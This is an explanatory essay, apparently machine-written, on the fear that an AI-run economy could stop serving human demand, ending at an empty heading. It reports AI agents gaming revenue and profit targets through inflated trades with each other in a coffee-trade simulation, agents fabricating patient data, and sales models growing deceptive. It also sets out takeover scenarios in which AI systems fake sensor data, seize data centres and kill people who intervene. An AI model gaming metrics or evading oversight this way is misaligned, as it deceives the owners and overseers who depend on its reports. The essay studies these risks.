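# The fear among alignment researchers that an AI-run economy would stop serving human demand

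## What it means for an economy to answer to human demand

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, fear that automated companies and AI agents will come to trade mainly with one another. People would then lose the influence they now have, as buyers, workers and owners, over what the economy produces. Paul Christiano described an early version of this fear in *What failure looks like*, a forum post he wrote in 2019 while he was a researcher at OpenAI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a longer case that focuses more on economics.

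### Final and derived demand

People now steer production through what they buy, as in Kulveit and colleagues' example of a cup of coffee. Someone who buys the coffee to drink it creates final demand, which is demand for something for its own sake rather than to produce something else. The café owner buys beans, milk and occasionally an espresso machine, but only because customers will probably want coffee tomorrow. This is derived demand, the demand for an input because it helps make something that someone else is expected to buy. The maker of the espresso machine in turn buys brass for the boiler, the brass foundry buys copper, the smelter buys ore, and the mine buys trucks and diesel. Nobody at the mine needs to care about coffee, but if enough people gave it up, cafés would stop ordering machines and suppliers all the way back to the mine would lose orders.

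A large part of all trade is already between businesses, so sales between firms, or between machines, are little evidence of whom production serves. That depends on who buys the final product.

National statisticians use the word "final" more loosely. They count a new server as final expenditure, under investment, because no other firm uses it up within the year. Here it counts as derived demand, because its owner plans to use it to sell something later. Government spending is harder to classify. Schools and roads serve people, but those people influence them through votes, if at all, and only indirectly through what they buy. So the part of gross domestic product (GDP) outside consumer spending is not a non-human part of the economy.

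### The circle of income and spending

People can steer the economy with their purchases only if they have money, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that this money comes mainly from people's ability to do useful work. Firms pay wages to workers and profits, interest and rent to owners. Workers and owners spend this money on what they want, and firms make more of whatever sells, hiring and paying people again to make it.

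Answering to human demand is a weak standard. People have influence in proportion to their money, so those with none have no influence. Markets also supply terrible things if people will pay for them; Kulveit and colleagues give the example of human trafficking. People also steer the economy deliberately, by striking, boycotting or refusing to work in certain industries, but Kulveit and colleagues treat these effects as small compared with those of ordinary buying and working. An economy that answers to human demand is therefore one that produces what people with money want, and the fear is that an AI-run economy would stop doing even that.

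Two ratios roughly measure how much of an economy's income and spending passes through people. Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at about 70% of GDP. They put the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, at about 60% and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century.

Consumer spending still came to about 68% of US GDP in the 2025 national accounts, but the labour share has fallen. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest level since the series began in 1947. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) compares that with 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) cites a different official measure, from the Commerce Department, in which pay and benefits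 made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half.

Differences in definition explain some of the gap between 60% and these newer numbers. Kulveit and colleagues took their figure from an international dataset that covers the whole economy. The BLS series covers nonfarm business, about 76% of GDP, and estimates the labour income of the self-employed by assuming they earn the same hourly pay as employees. The Commerce Department figure leaves the self-employed out. But definitions don't explain a fall of eleven points within one series, which is hard to reconcile with "remarkably stable".

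The labour share began to fall around 2000, long before AI could do office work, so its fall does not show that the fear is coming true. A smaller share also doesn't have to mean smaller pay. According to the BLS, real hourly compensation fell only 0.1% over the year to mid-2026, while nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 17.8%. More importantly, consumption was around two thirds of GDP in 2000 and is slightly higher now, because households have kept up their spending with money from other sources, including dividends, state benefits and borrowing. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a falling labour share must eventually cut what households can buy, unless redistribution changes on an unprecedented scale. They have in mind a labour share that tends towards zero, so a quarter-century in which it fell from 64% to 53% does not refute them. But it does suggest that the labour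 and consumption shares are less closely linked than their account implies, and that the first change is in whose demand steers the economy, with owners gaining influence and wage earners losing it.

### Three kinds of AI buyer

AI systems now place orders themselves. Whether such an order is a step away from human demand depends on whose money the system spends and on whose behalf.

A shopping agent spends a person's money as that person instructs. In April 2025 Amazon began testing Buy for Me, a feature in which a customer picks a product that Amazon does not stock and an AI agent buys it from another seller's website using the customer's details. Although software makes the purchase, the final demand comes from a human.

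A purchasing agent buys inputs for a firm that people own. One of Anthropic's Claude models did similar work for about a month in spring 2025, when Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let it run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model looked for products, ordered stock and set prices, while Andon Labs staff played the wholesaler and filled the shelves. The shop lost money. The model's demand for snacks was ordinary derived demand, because it bought them expecting office workers to buy them.

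Of the three buyers, only the self-directed one would add a new, non-human source of final demand. Suppose an AI system held money that no person could take back, and spent it on computing time because its goal was to stay in operation or to complete some calculation nobody had asked for. The supply chain from the copper mine would then end with the AI system's purchase.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no clear case of a self-directed AI buyer. The closest examples are experiments with cryptocurrency. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that had been posting about its wish for funds, but the chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, managed the wallet. Kulveit and colleagues think such buyers are possible. They write that some AI systems may come to effectively own themselves, and that AI systems may command a growing share of economic resources.

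The boundary is less clear than the examples suggest. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms may let AI systems decide on hiring, investment and suppliers, and that consumers may rely on AI for product recommendations. A shopping agent told to "keep the house stocked" has to decide for itself most of what the household wants. A purchasing agent may work for owners who stopped reading its reports years ago. In both cases the money still legally belongs to a person, so one could insist that the demand is human, but at some point that is true only on paper. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how weak human ownership can become before it stops meaning anything.

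### The case of data centres

Data-centre construction is an obvious test of the distinction, because companies putting up buildings full of chips for software to use looks so much like what the researchers fear. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from a first estimate of 3.4%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to stronger business investment, which was fuelled by the AI buildout and software spending. Brown also notes that inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in October, so for at least a month companies were building data centres while consumer spending was not growing.

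The company that builds a data centre expects to rent computing power to AI developers. The developers expect to sell subscriptions and services to people and to firms, and the firms expect to sell to people. Demand for the data centre therefore derives from a forecast of human spending. Some of the financing is circular. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which was to fill its data centres with Nvidia's chips. Such an arrangement can delay the need for paying outside customers but can't remove it. If the expected sales don't arrive, investors lose their money and construction stops, much as it did for the telecom companies that had laid too much fibre by 2001. Some of the people who pay for data centres may care less about sales than about beating their rivals, but that is also a human goal.

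Growth figures could not show whether an economy still serves human demand. If a self-directed AI buyer ordered a thousand servers through a company, the national accounts would record them as investment by that company, just as they record servers that a bank buys. Detecting the first signs of non-human final demand would require knowing who expects to get paid, by whom, and for what, and official statistics do not include that information.

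### Why this is not the fear of a slump

A more familiar worry about automation is a demand slump, in which machines replace workers, the workers lose their wages, and firms cut production because too few people can afford what they make. A slump hurts owners as well as workers, so nearly everyone has a reason to end it, and governments can respond with known remedies, such as sending people money or cutting interest rates.

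Alignment researchers worry about an economy that keeps growing without wage earners as customers. There could still be buyers for its output, because all output is also somebody's income. Income that no longer goes to wages goes to owners, who can spend it on more machines.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Income of owners | 40 | 270 |
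| Consumer spending | 70 | 90 |
| Investment in machines | 30 | 210 |

Suppose workers spend all they earn. In the second column they have lost half their income, while owners consume 60 and invest the other 210 in machines. Output has tripled and everything produced is sold. Consumer spending has risen, but its share of output has fallen from 70% to 30%, and the economy now mostly builds equipment. No firm would notice anything wrong in its sales figures. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of outcome, where GDP grows fast and the economy looks healthy by the usual measures, but growth has less and less to do with what people need.

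Economists will quickly notice that the table doesn't explain why owners would keep buying machines when there are fewer and fewer people to sell to. Ordinarily they wouldn't, and investment would fall until it matched what people were likely to buy. There seem to be two possible exceptions. The owners may themselves want what the machines make, such as mansions or rockets, in which case production still answers to human demand, but only that of very few people. Or the machines may sell to other automated producers in a loop that needs no human customer. This second possibility is stranger and needs its own argument.

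### Intent alignment

The dispute also depends on the concept of intent alignment. In Christiano's sense, an AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what the person or organisation it works for wants. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its owner likes them has made a mistake, but it is still aligned because it was trying to do what its owner wanted.

The definition covers one system and its owner. It leaves open whether the owner's wishes are good for anyone else, and what happens when millions of such systems compete on behalf of different owners. For example, a purchasing agent whose owner asked for lower costs might drop every supplier with human staff because the automated suppliers are cheaper. That agent is doing what its owner wants, and so is a rival firm's agent that does the same a week later.

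Christiano said in a comment on his 2019 post that it was meant to show what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that solving it would not be enough. They think a long series of purchases, each approved by the owner, could by themselves shrink people's role in the circle of income and spending until they hardly mattered to the economy.

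## Christiano's account: people still buy and own, but no longer get what they want

Christiano's *What failure looks like*, published on 17 March 2019, describes an economy in which people go on buying products and owning shares. Over time, what they buy and own reflects their wants less and has less effect on what happens.

### Why measurable goals win

In Christiano's first example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works, because the result is quick and easy to observe. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder. No quick result shows whether the help was any good, so the helper has to understand why some advice would lead to a good outcome. Christiano also says that raising someone's reported life satisfaction is easier than helping them live well, and that increasing their wealth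 on paper is easier than increasing their control over resources.

Institutions already favour the measurable goal in each pair. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it searches a huge number of strategies for those that score well. Human thinking about the future doesn't improve in this way, so it has less and less influence on what happens. When a commenter objected that a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals, Christiano agreed that AI need not have this bias. He was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with methods like the current ones.

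People will try to use these methods by giving them measurable proxies for what they care about. Profit is a reasonable proxy for value to customers as long as the easiest way to raise it is to make something customers like. Firms that can search much more effectively for ways to raise profit may find easier ones. Christiano writes that serving consumers, as measured by profit, eventually "mostly means manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft."

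In his other market example, investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and sometimes try to use the profits to change the world, but eventually their advisers only manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect. Suppose an investor pays to clean up a river and receives photographs, test results and grateful letters. If faking this evidence costs less than cleaning the river, and the investor has no other way to check, a system that aims to satisfy the investor will fake it.

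For a while people notice such problems, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. But as the economy gets more complicated, people can no longer work out the fixes themselves. They hand that job to systems that also learn by trial and error, and so also need a measurable target. A country that slows this process falls behind its rivals. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because the systems are good at making the economy look prosperous.

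In this world, all final demand could still come from people. Consumer spending could keep its share of GDP and shareholders could receive every dividend, so the usual ratios need not change. But a sale would no longer reliably show that a product serves the buyer. A firm that has manipulated someone into buying its product learns from the sale that the manipulation worked, and makes more of the same.

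The weakest step in Christiano's argument is from "sometimes" to "mostly". Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has pointed out that since the industrial revolution societies have used more and more proxies and optimised them more heavily, while life has kept getting better. That record can't rule out a level of complexity beyond which repairs stop working, but Christiano gives no way to tell where that level is.

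### AI-run firms that gamed their targets

In 2019 there was little direct evidence on how AI systems would behave if they ran companies under pressure to meet a numerical target. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated coffee trade. AI agents ran all six firms: two farms, two roasters and two retailers that sold to simulated consumers. In ordinary runs of 90 simulated days, each agent had instructions to maximise its net income. Each model under evaluation ran one of the roasters, and none ever traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message.

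The researchers then gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 over 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target. They told each agent that the board would replace it if it missed the target and that only revenue counted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, and one of four models ran the other. In one run where GPT-6 Astra ran both, the roasters sold each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each booked $30,000 in revenue, and neither had more coffee to sell than before.

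A profit target of $8,000 led to a similar trick, because the simulation's accounts recorded profit when a sale was delivered but valued purchased stock at the price paid. Two GPT-6 Astra agents sold each other a single kilogram for $12,000. One of them then turned down real orders from both retailers, because roasting would have used up the $12,000 kilogram first. Such trades became rare when the researchers changed the accounts to write down overpriced stock at the end of the run.

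| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Profit target | Profit target with stock written down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

*Runs in which the two roasters traded with each other at inflated prices.*

The pair of GPT-6 Astra agents also found a way around the new rule. Towards the end of the run, they stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the rule allowed. This closely resembles the pattern Christiano described, in which people fix a proxy and the systems then find another gap in it. It is also a small example of automated firms neglecting consumers to trade with each other.

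But the experiment had only three runs per pairing, and its instructions described profit as irrelevant and left the method entirely to the agent, which is close to requesting the behaviour. One added sentence, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, was enough to end the inflated trades, and the agents turned to legitimate methods such as selling below cost. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused the trades even without such a sentence. Christiano's argument holds only if simple fixes like these stop working as systems become more capable, and a 30-day simulation can't show whether they will.

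El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested something closer to Christiano's example of manipulated consumers. They had two small open models write sales pitches for real products, let simulated shoppers choose between pairs of pitches, and trained the models on the winning pitches. After one kind of training, Meta's Llama model won about 56% of contests against the untrained version. Human participants preferred its pitches at the same rate, in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

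El and Zou correctly call this a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but it amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Misrepresentation also rose in the other model, Alibaba's Qwen, whose sales hardly improved, so it is unclear whether deception sold the products. Training for sales made both models somewhat less honest, but this is very far from a market that runs mostly on manipulation.

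How often agents cheat depends heavily on the test. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put models in 40 scenarios with performance targets, and most of them misbehaved in at least 25% of runs, for example by inventing patient data. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, even the worst model tried to exploit the grading in only 5.3% of its attempts. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the final check used a separate clean copy of the code. So a well-guarded measure can stay reliable, at least when someone knows in advance what a correct result looks like, but few people know that about a company's effect on its customers.

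### Systems that seek influence

The second part of the 2019 post is about influence-seeking behaviour, which aims to gain and keep power or resources regardless of the task's purpose. Corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth already behave this way. Training an AI system amounts to searching through many possible ways of behaving and keeping those that score well. A system that sought influence and understood its situation would also score well, because doing a job well is a good way to be given more to do. Its trainers therefore couldn't use the score alone to tell it apart from a system that was simply trying to do the job.

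Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals make influence useful, while the intended goal is a narrow target, which suggests it could happen often. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Overall, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

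It would then be hard to remove, because giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice rewards them for seeming nice. This problem exists today. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them, and already adjust their behavior to what the evaluator seems to want.

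At first, influence-seeking systems would gain resources by being useful. They would sell good services, make money for themselves and their owners, and give sensible advice. Part of the income would end up serving the systems' own aims, which is the closest the 2019 post comes to describing an AI that buys things for its own purposes. Christiano does not discuss what such systems would buy.

Now and then an automated system would fail openly, such as a company that takes the money and disappears. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see one large enough to justify expensive precautions. Meanwhile they depend more and more on automation, until they could no longer recover if many systems failed at once, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. From then on, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from taking control than from cooperating. Christiano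 expects the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, when a few systems go wrong and the disruption sets off others. It could also happen without violence, if military leaders gave an order one day and their automated forces ignored it.

Readers of the post asked why the systems would act together, since the most influential ones would have the most to lose from a collapse and so might police each other. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, compared the situation to a revolt. Each system behaves while it expects the others to crush a lone rebel, but nothing deters it once it expects them to join in. A shock such as a war could move the systems from obedience to revolt without any plot beforehand. The argument requires the most capable systems to share the same flaw, and Christiano called his conclusions speculative, with probabilities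 in the tens of percent.

### The 2021 story

The picture of factories that mostly supply other factories comes from a longer story Christiano published in April 2021, which opens with an investment boom. AI systems run factories, warehouses and construction sites, and AI-run funds invest based on audits that other AI systems wrote. Investors can't tell whether the boom is a bubble, but they can see huge solar farms going up and don't want to miss out.

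Soon nobody can judge a factory design or an investment argument on its merits, so people judge by results. They check that dividends arrive, that customers like the products and that the numbers in their accounts go up. In one early failure, a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. In another, a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. People respond by penalising systems for fraud discovered later, auditing the auditors and adding more cameras and sensors, and for years this works.

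By this stage the automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories, and most of the new industry supplies construction several steps away from any human use. Some of the output still reaches people, who get beautiful new homes, good products and returns on their investments. But they can no longer find out what a given order is for, even by following a machine part along the supply chain as one could follow copper from the mine to the café. A country that stopped would become militarily irrelevant unless its rivals stopped too.

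The story ends when the tools for detecting problems fail and no report shows the failure. AI systems plant weaknesses in the sensors, seize data centres and replace the incoming data so that every measure people had asked for shows its best possible value. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Christiano placed this story, which was not his main forecast, at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on each of three axes: alignment is harder than he expected, society copes more competently, and the outcome is worse. In a later exchange with the AI researcher Andrew Critch, he said that every machine in the story was misaligned. Each searched for plans whose results people would judge good in hindsight, regardless of whether people actually got what they wanted. The story is therefore not evidence that markets would sideline people even if every AI system did what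 its owner wanted. An aligned adviser, for example, would have told its client that the sensors were becoming unreliable.

### Is this an ordinary principal-agent problem?

The economist Robin Hanson thought that his field had already studied this fear and found little to support it. When people pay an agent to act for them and can't see everything it knows and does, the agent can often get more than it would have accepted for the job, an excess economists call an agency rent. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the 2019 post, Hanson argued that what people lose to these rents plausibly grows in proportion to what agents do. If people delegate twice as much and get about twice the value, they may also lose twice as much to their agents, but they still come out ahead. Christiano's argument seemed to require losses to grow so much faster than gains that people ended up far worse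 off.

Hanson knew of nothing in the literature to support this. Models in that literature typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are still modest. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to manage the kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable agents, and he suspected the opposite.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in February 2020, after asking Christiano what he had meant. Christiano told them that his scenario did not need unusually large agency rents, because ordinary rents would gradually make AI systems rich as a group. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. The main loss in this version is people's share of influence, which shrinks even if they grow richer. They would become worse off in absolute terms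 only if they lost a war with the AI systems or a race against them for scarce resources.

Carlier and Davidson concluded that the economic literature is consistent with AI agents earning some rents, and could help estimate how much. Rents are higher when tasks are complex and hard to monitor, while competition among AI systems, which are easy to copy, should lower them. But the literature covers only what agents extract on the job, not what they do with their wealth afterwards. It also has little on agents who are smarter than the people they work for. After a long search and conversations with several specialists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.

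Most of these models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that if this assumption fails, a principal can easily reward a disastrous action she never thought of, and that this result may be too obvious for economists to have paid it much attention. They were discussing a different scenario, a sudden accident with a single powerful system, but the point applies equally to a company that raises its profit in a way no customer or regulator foresaw. The modest losses Hanson describes come mostly from models that leave out such surprises.

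Still, Hanson had a point about the post as Christiano wrote it, and Carlier and Davidson themselves called his reading reasonable. If companies mostly manipulated and robbed their customers, those customers would be worse off, which is the large loss Hanson was asking about. Christiano's clarification avoids the objection because his argument no longer depends on companies doing this. It now rests on the prospect of AI systems that save, accumulate capital and eventually control most of it. Hanson had also mentioned this prospect, but as a well-known concern separate from Christiano's. It requires AI systems to be able to keep what they earn, which their owners currently collect.

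### What Christiano fears now

Christiano has sounded more alarmed recently, but his statements are about AI companies, not consumer markets. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) argues that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and seek power and resources. He adds that public evidence from recent incidents suggests the danger is not just theoretical. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. By mid-November, he told Patel (2026) in the interview *Paul Christiano* that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down.

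These estimates add little support to the slower, economic version of the fear. The 2019 post assumed that AI would spread widely through the economy before things went wrong, but Christiano wrote there that faster progress made this less likely. If progress was fast enough, he expected the same basic problems to arise inside an AI lab instead. If superintelligence arrived within a year, automated companies would have little time to learn how to manipulate their customers.

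## Could automated companies trade only with one another?

A closed production loop is a set of producers that supply all of one another's inputs and need no human workers or customers. In *Ascended Economy?*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016) imagined a loop of just two companies. One buys steel and makes mining robots, and the other buys mining robots and makes steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, they can keep trading whether or not anyone else wants steel or robots.

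### The steel and robot loop

Such a loop grows only if each robot produces more than it takes to build one. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and mines enough ore for 12 tonnes before it wears out. Then 1,000 tonnes of steel make 100 robots, which yield 1,200 tonnes, which make 120 robots. The loop grows by 20% a cycle with no human customer, and after 25 cycles it is about 95 times its original size. If each robot yielded only 9 tonnes, the loop would shrink by 10% a cycle and die out unless outsiders supplied more steel. A real loop would also have to make at least as much electricity and as many chips and spare parts as it used.

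So a loop like this could exist in principle. But the 2 extra tonnes per robot are profit, and somebody decides what to do with them. If the owners sold them to a car factory, the loop would stay the same size and supply people with steel indefinitely. It grows without serving anyone only if all the profit goes into more robots every cycle.

Alexander himself saw a reason to doubt that companies would end up trading only with one another. The economy began with people and no companies, so the first companies had to sell to people. Later companies could sell to those companies, but every company exists because of some human demand further along the chain. Similarly, one fund may own a company and another may own that fund, but the original money came from a person. Someone rich could pay for a steel and robot loop on purpose, but it is hard to see why they would, so the loop would have to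 form by accident.

Alexander's example of an accident is a pair of pricing algorithms that raised the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million, but this only changed a listing on a website. The simulated coffee roasters that traded with each other at inflated prices came closer to a closed economy, but adding one sentence to their instructions stopped them. A loop the size of an economy would need many such accidents to fit together, with every company in it ignoring customers who had money to spend. Alexander admitted that he couldn't judge the odds, but noted that it would only have to happen once.

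Alexander also worried that small deviations would add up. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the final customer, and each layer serves the next one slightly wrongly, the mine might end up doing something no customer wants. If each layer delivered 99% of what the next one wanted, and these losses compounded, the customer would get only 37% of what they wanted after a hundred layers. At 95% per layer, they would get less than 1%. His real-world example was a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could profit from the time a signal takes to cross the Atlantic. He wasn't sure whose needs that served.

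But errors multiply like this only if nobody corrects them along the way. A smelter that receives bad ore changes suppliers without needing to know anything about the final customer. Errors should therefore build up mostly where buyers can't judge what they are getting, which is also the weak point in Christiano's scenarios.

### Critch's production web

On 31 March 2021 Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In Critch's scenario, competition creates the network of automated companies that arose by accident in Alexander's account. Critch calls this network a production web.

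In the story, software first analyses a company's cash flow, communications and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers then discover that it can direct their staff almost without them. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces even the chief executive. The most automated companies negotiate faster than the others and begin to trade with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them, and together they can soon operate without outside input. Within a few years, most of their human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

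At this stage people are doing well, because the companies sell them huge quantities of goods very cheaply. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors with no paper trail. Even board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or just keep them content. Antitrust law doesn't help, because it depends on harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. By the time people agree that the companies' goals threaten human survival, the companies' facilities are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs, so the companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

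Critch tells four versions of the story, which differ in their details but end the same way. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so the stricter ones relax their rules or lose significance. The fastest version takes little more than a year and starts with self-running software organisations that trade in a new cryptocurrency.

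He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. One person may wander off and another may take the lead, but the group still gets there. If you wanted to keep one person away from the restaurant, it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than that person's alone. He argues that, similarly, aligning or shutting down one company would not stop the production web, and that society would also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

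Competition explains why the companies automate and prefer fast trading partners, but it explains less well why they stop paying their owners.

### Would aligned companies do the same?

Several readers raised this problem in the comments. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, wrote that the companies' software seemed to be misaligned in the ordinary sense, since it wasn't doing what its owners wanted. Christiano agreed. He argued that an aligned company would also automate fully, join the same network of trades and produce just as efficiently, so it would have large profits to pay to its shareholders. He asked Critch to identify the point at which an aligned company would decide to use its resources against their interests. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the situation to the board if things were going badly. If food or oxygen ran short, he added, the company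 would presumably work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity for its factories.

Critch replied that the boards give up their oversight themselves. At first the board meets regularly with the automated chief executive and corrects it. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't agree to slow down together. Critch noted that antitrust law is one obstacle.

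Christiano still considered such a system misaligned. In his view, an executive that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants, or that won't return the owners' property when asked, is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He and Critch disagree partly about the word "alignment". Christiano means intent alignment, while Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and worries about small shortfalls, pointing out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1. Critch's argument resembles Alexander's about layers and has the same weakness. Christiano has the better argument here, because a system that was really trying to serve its owner would look for its own errors and ask when it was unsure. A board that stops meeting a loyal executive should therefore expect more mistakes, but not the loss of the company.

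His reply leaves two gaps, though. First, as another commenter pointed out, companies aim to raise their share price, which is not the same as benefiting their shareholders. Someone can own shares in a company that is poisoning her drinking water. Second, Critch is right that aligning each company with its owner doesn't protect shared resources. If a hundred companies pump water from one river, each owner may want to keep pumping for as long as the others do, and a perfectly aligned company will keep pumping.

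The usual solution is a government, and the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman argued that governments would step in. He thought very few of them mattered. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. Such powers regulate companies and have invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe, they would tell leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was going to die, and the leaders could force a slowdown. Shulman thought most of the risk would be removed if each system were reasonably well aligned with its user. He acknowledged that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks anyway, and that his argument would weaken if AI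 let small firms or countries match the great powers.

Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3% at most.

Shulman's argument is strongest against the end of Critch's story, because no leader gains from running out of oxygen. It is weaker against the middle, when voters are enjoying cheap goods and advisers can only warn of something distant. Shulman expected leaders to respond as they have to the threat of nuclear war rather than as they have to climate change. That seems right for a sudden and certain danger, but much of the production web's growth is gradual, and the danger it poses is uncertain.

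### How quickly would owners who spend fall behind?

Critch also made an argument that doesn't depend on anyone losing control of a company. He thought that entities that seek only to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those that also want other things, such as good relationships with their children. An owner who spends part of her income on living well has less to reinvest, so her share of the economy shrinks. Christiano agreed that this effect exists but thought it was far too slow to matter.

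A simple model shows how slow. Suppose everyone earns the same rate of return, r, on their wealth and saves a fixed part of that income. The wealth of an owner who saves a part s grows at the rate s × r. Total wealth grows at S × r, where S is the average savings rate. When total wealth has grown by a factor of G, the owner's wealth has grown by G^(s/S), and her share of the total has changed by a factor of

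G^(s/S − 1)

In Christiano's example, the average savings rate is 99%, one owner saves 95%, and the economy grows 10,000-fold. The owner's share changes in proportion to the size of the economy raised to the power of about −0.04, so she keeps about 69% of her original share. Christiano said the share would fall by about half, which is closer to the result if people save out of their whole wealth. In that case, each time the economy doubles, the owner keeps 95% of her wealth and others keep 99% of theirs. After the 13.3 doublings in 10,000-fold growth, she has about 58% of her original share.

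| Owner's savings rate | Part of original share kept | Growth in owner's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 10,000 times |
| 95% | 69% | about 6,900 times |
| 80% | 17% | about 1,700 times |
| 50% | 1% | about 105 times |
| 0% | 0.01% | none |

*Results after the economy has grown 10,000-fold, with an average savings rate of 99% and equal returns for all.*

An owner who saves half her income loses almost all her relative influence but still becomes about 105 times richer. Whether she can live well on that depends on what she needs to buy. If the price of land rose as much as the economy grew, she could afford only a hundredth as much land as before.

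The model leaves out several things that could matter more than savings rates. Christiano pointed out that taxes typically move far more wealth than this from people who save a lot to people who save little, which would help the spender. He also thought that seizure of property in wars had typically shifted wealth much faster. Unequal returns can also matter a great deal. If the owner who saves 95% earns only four fifths of the average return, perhaps because she can't tell a good AI-run fund from a bad one, she ends up with 12% of her original share instead of 69%. Someone who owns no assets and has lost her wages would have no share at all under the formula.

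Critch accepted that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but he thought ignoring human values could bring a larger advantage early on. He imagined two rival societies. In one, a faction that cares only about efficiency becomes more influential and makes the society more productive, so the other society copies it to keep up. The production-minded parts of both societies then cooperate so well that they overwhelm the people they were supposed to work for.

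Christiano asked why automated companies would cooperate. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese competitor would lose money, and the market would favour manufacturers that charged for theirs. Critch answered that automated companies would be better at negotiating, so two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That explains how companies could strike good deals, but not why their human shareholders would do badly from them, and the two did not settle the matter.

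### Experiments with groups of agents

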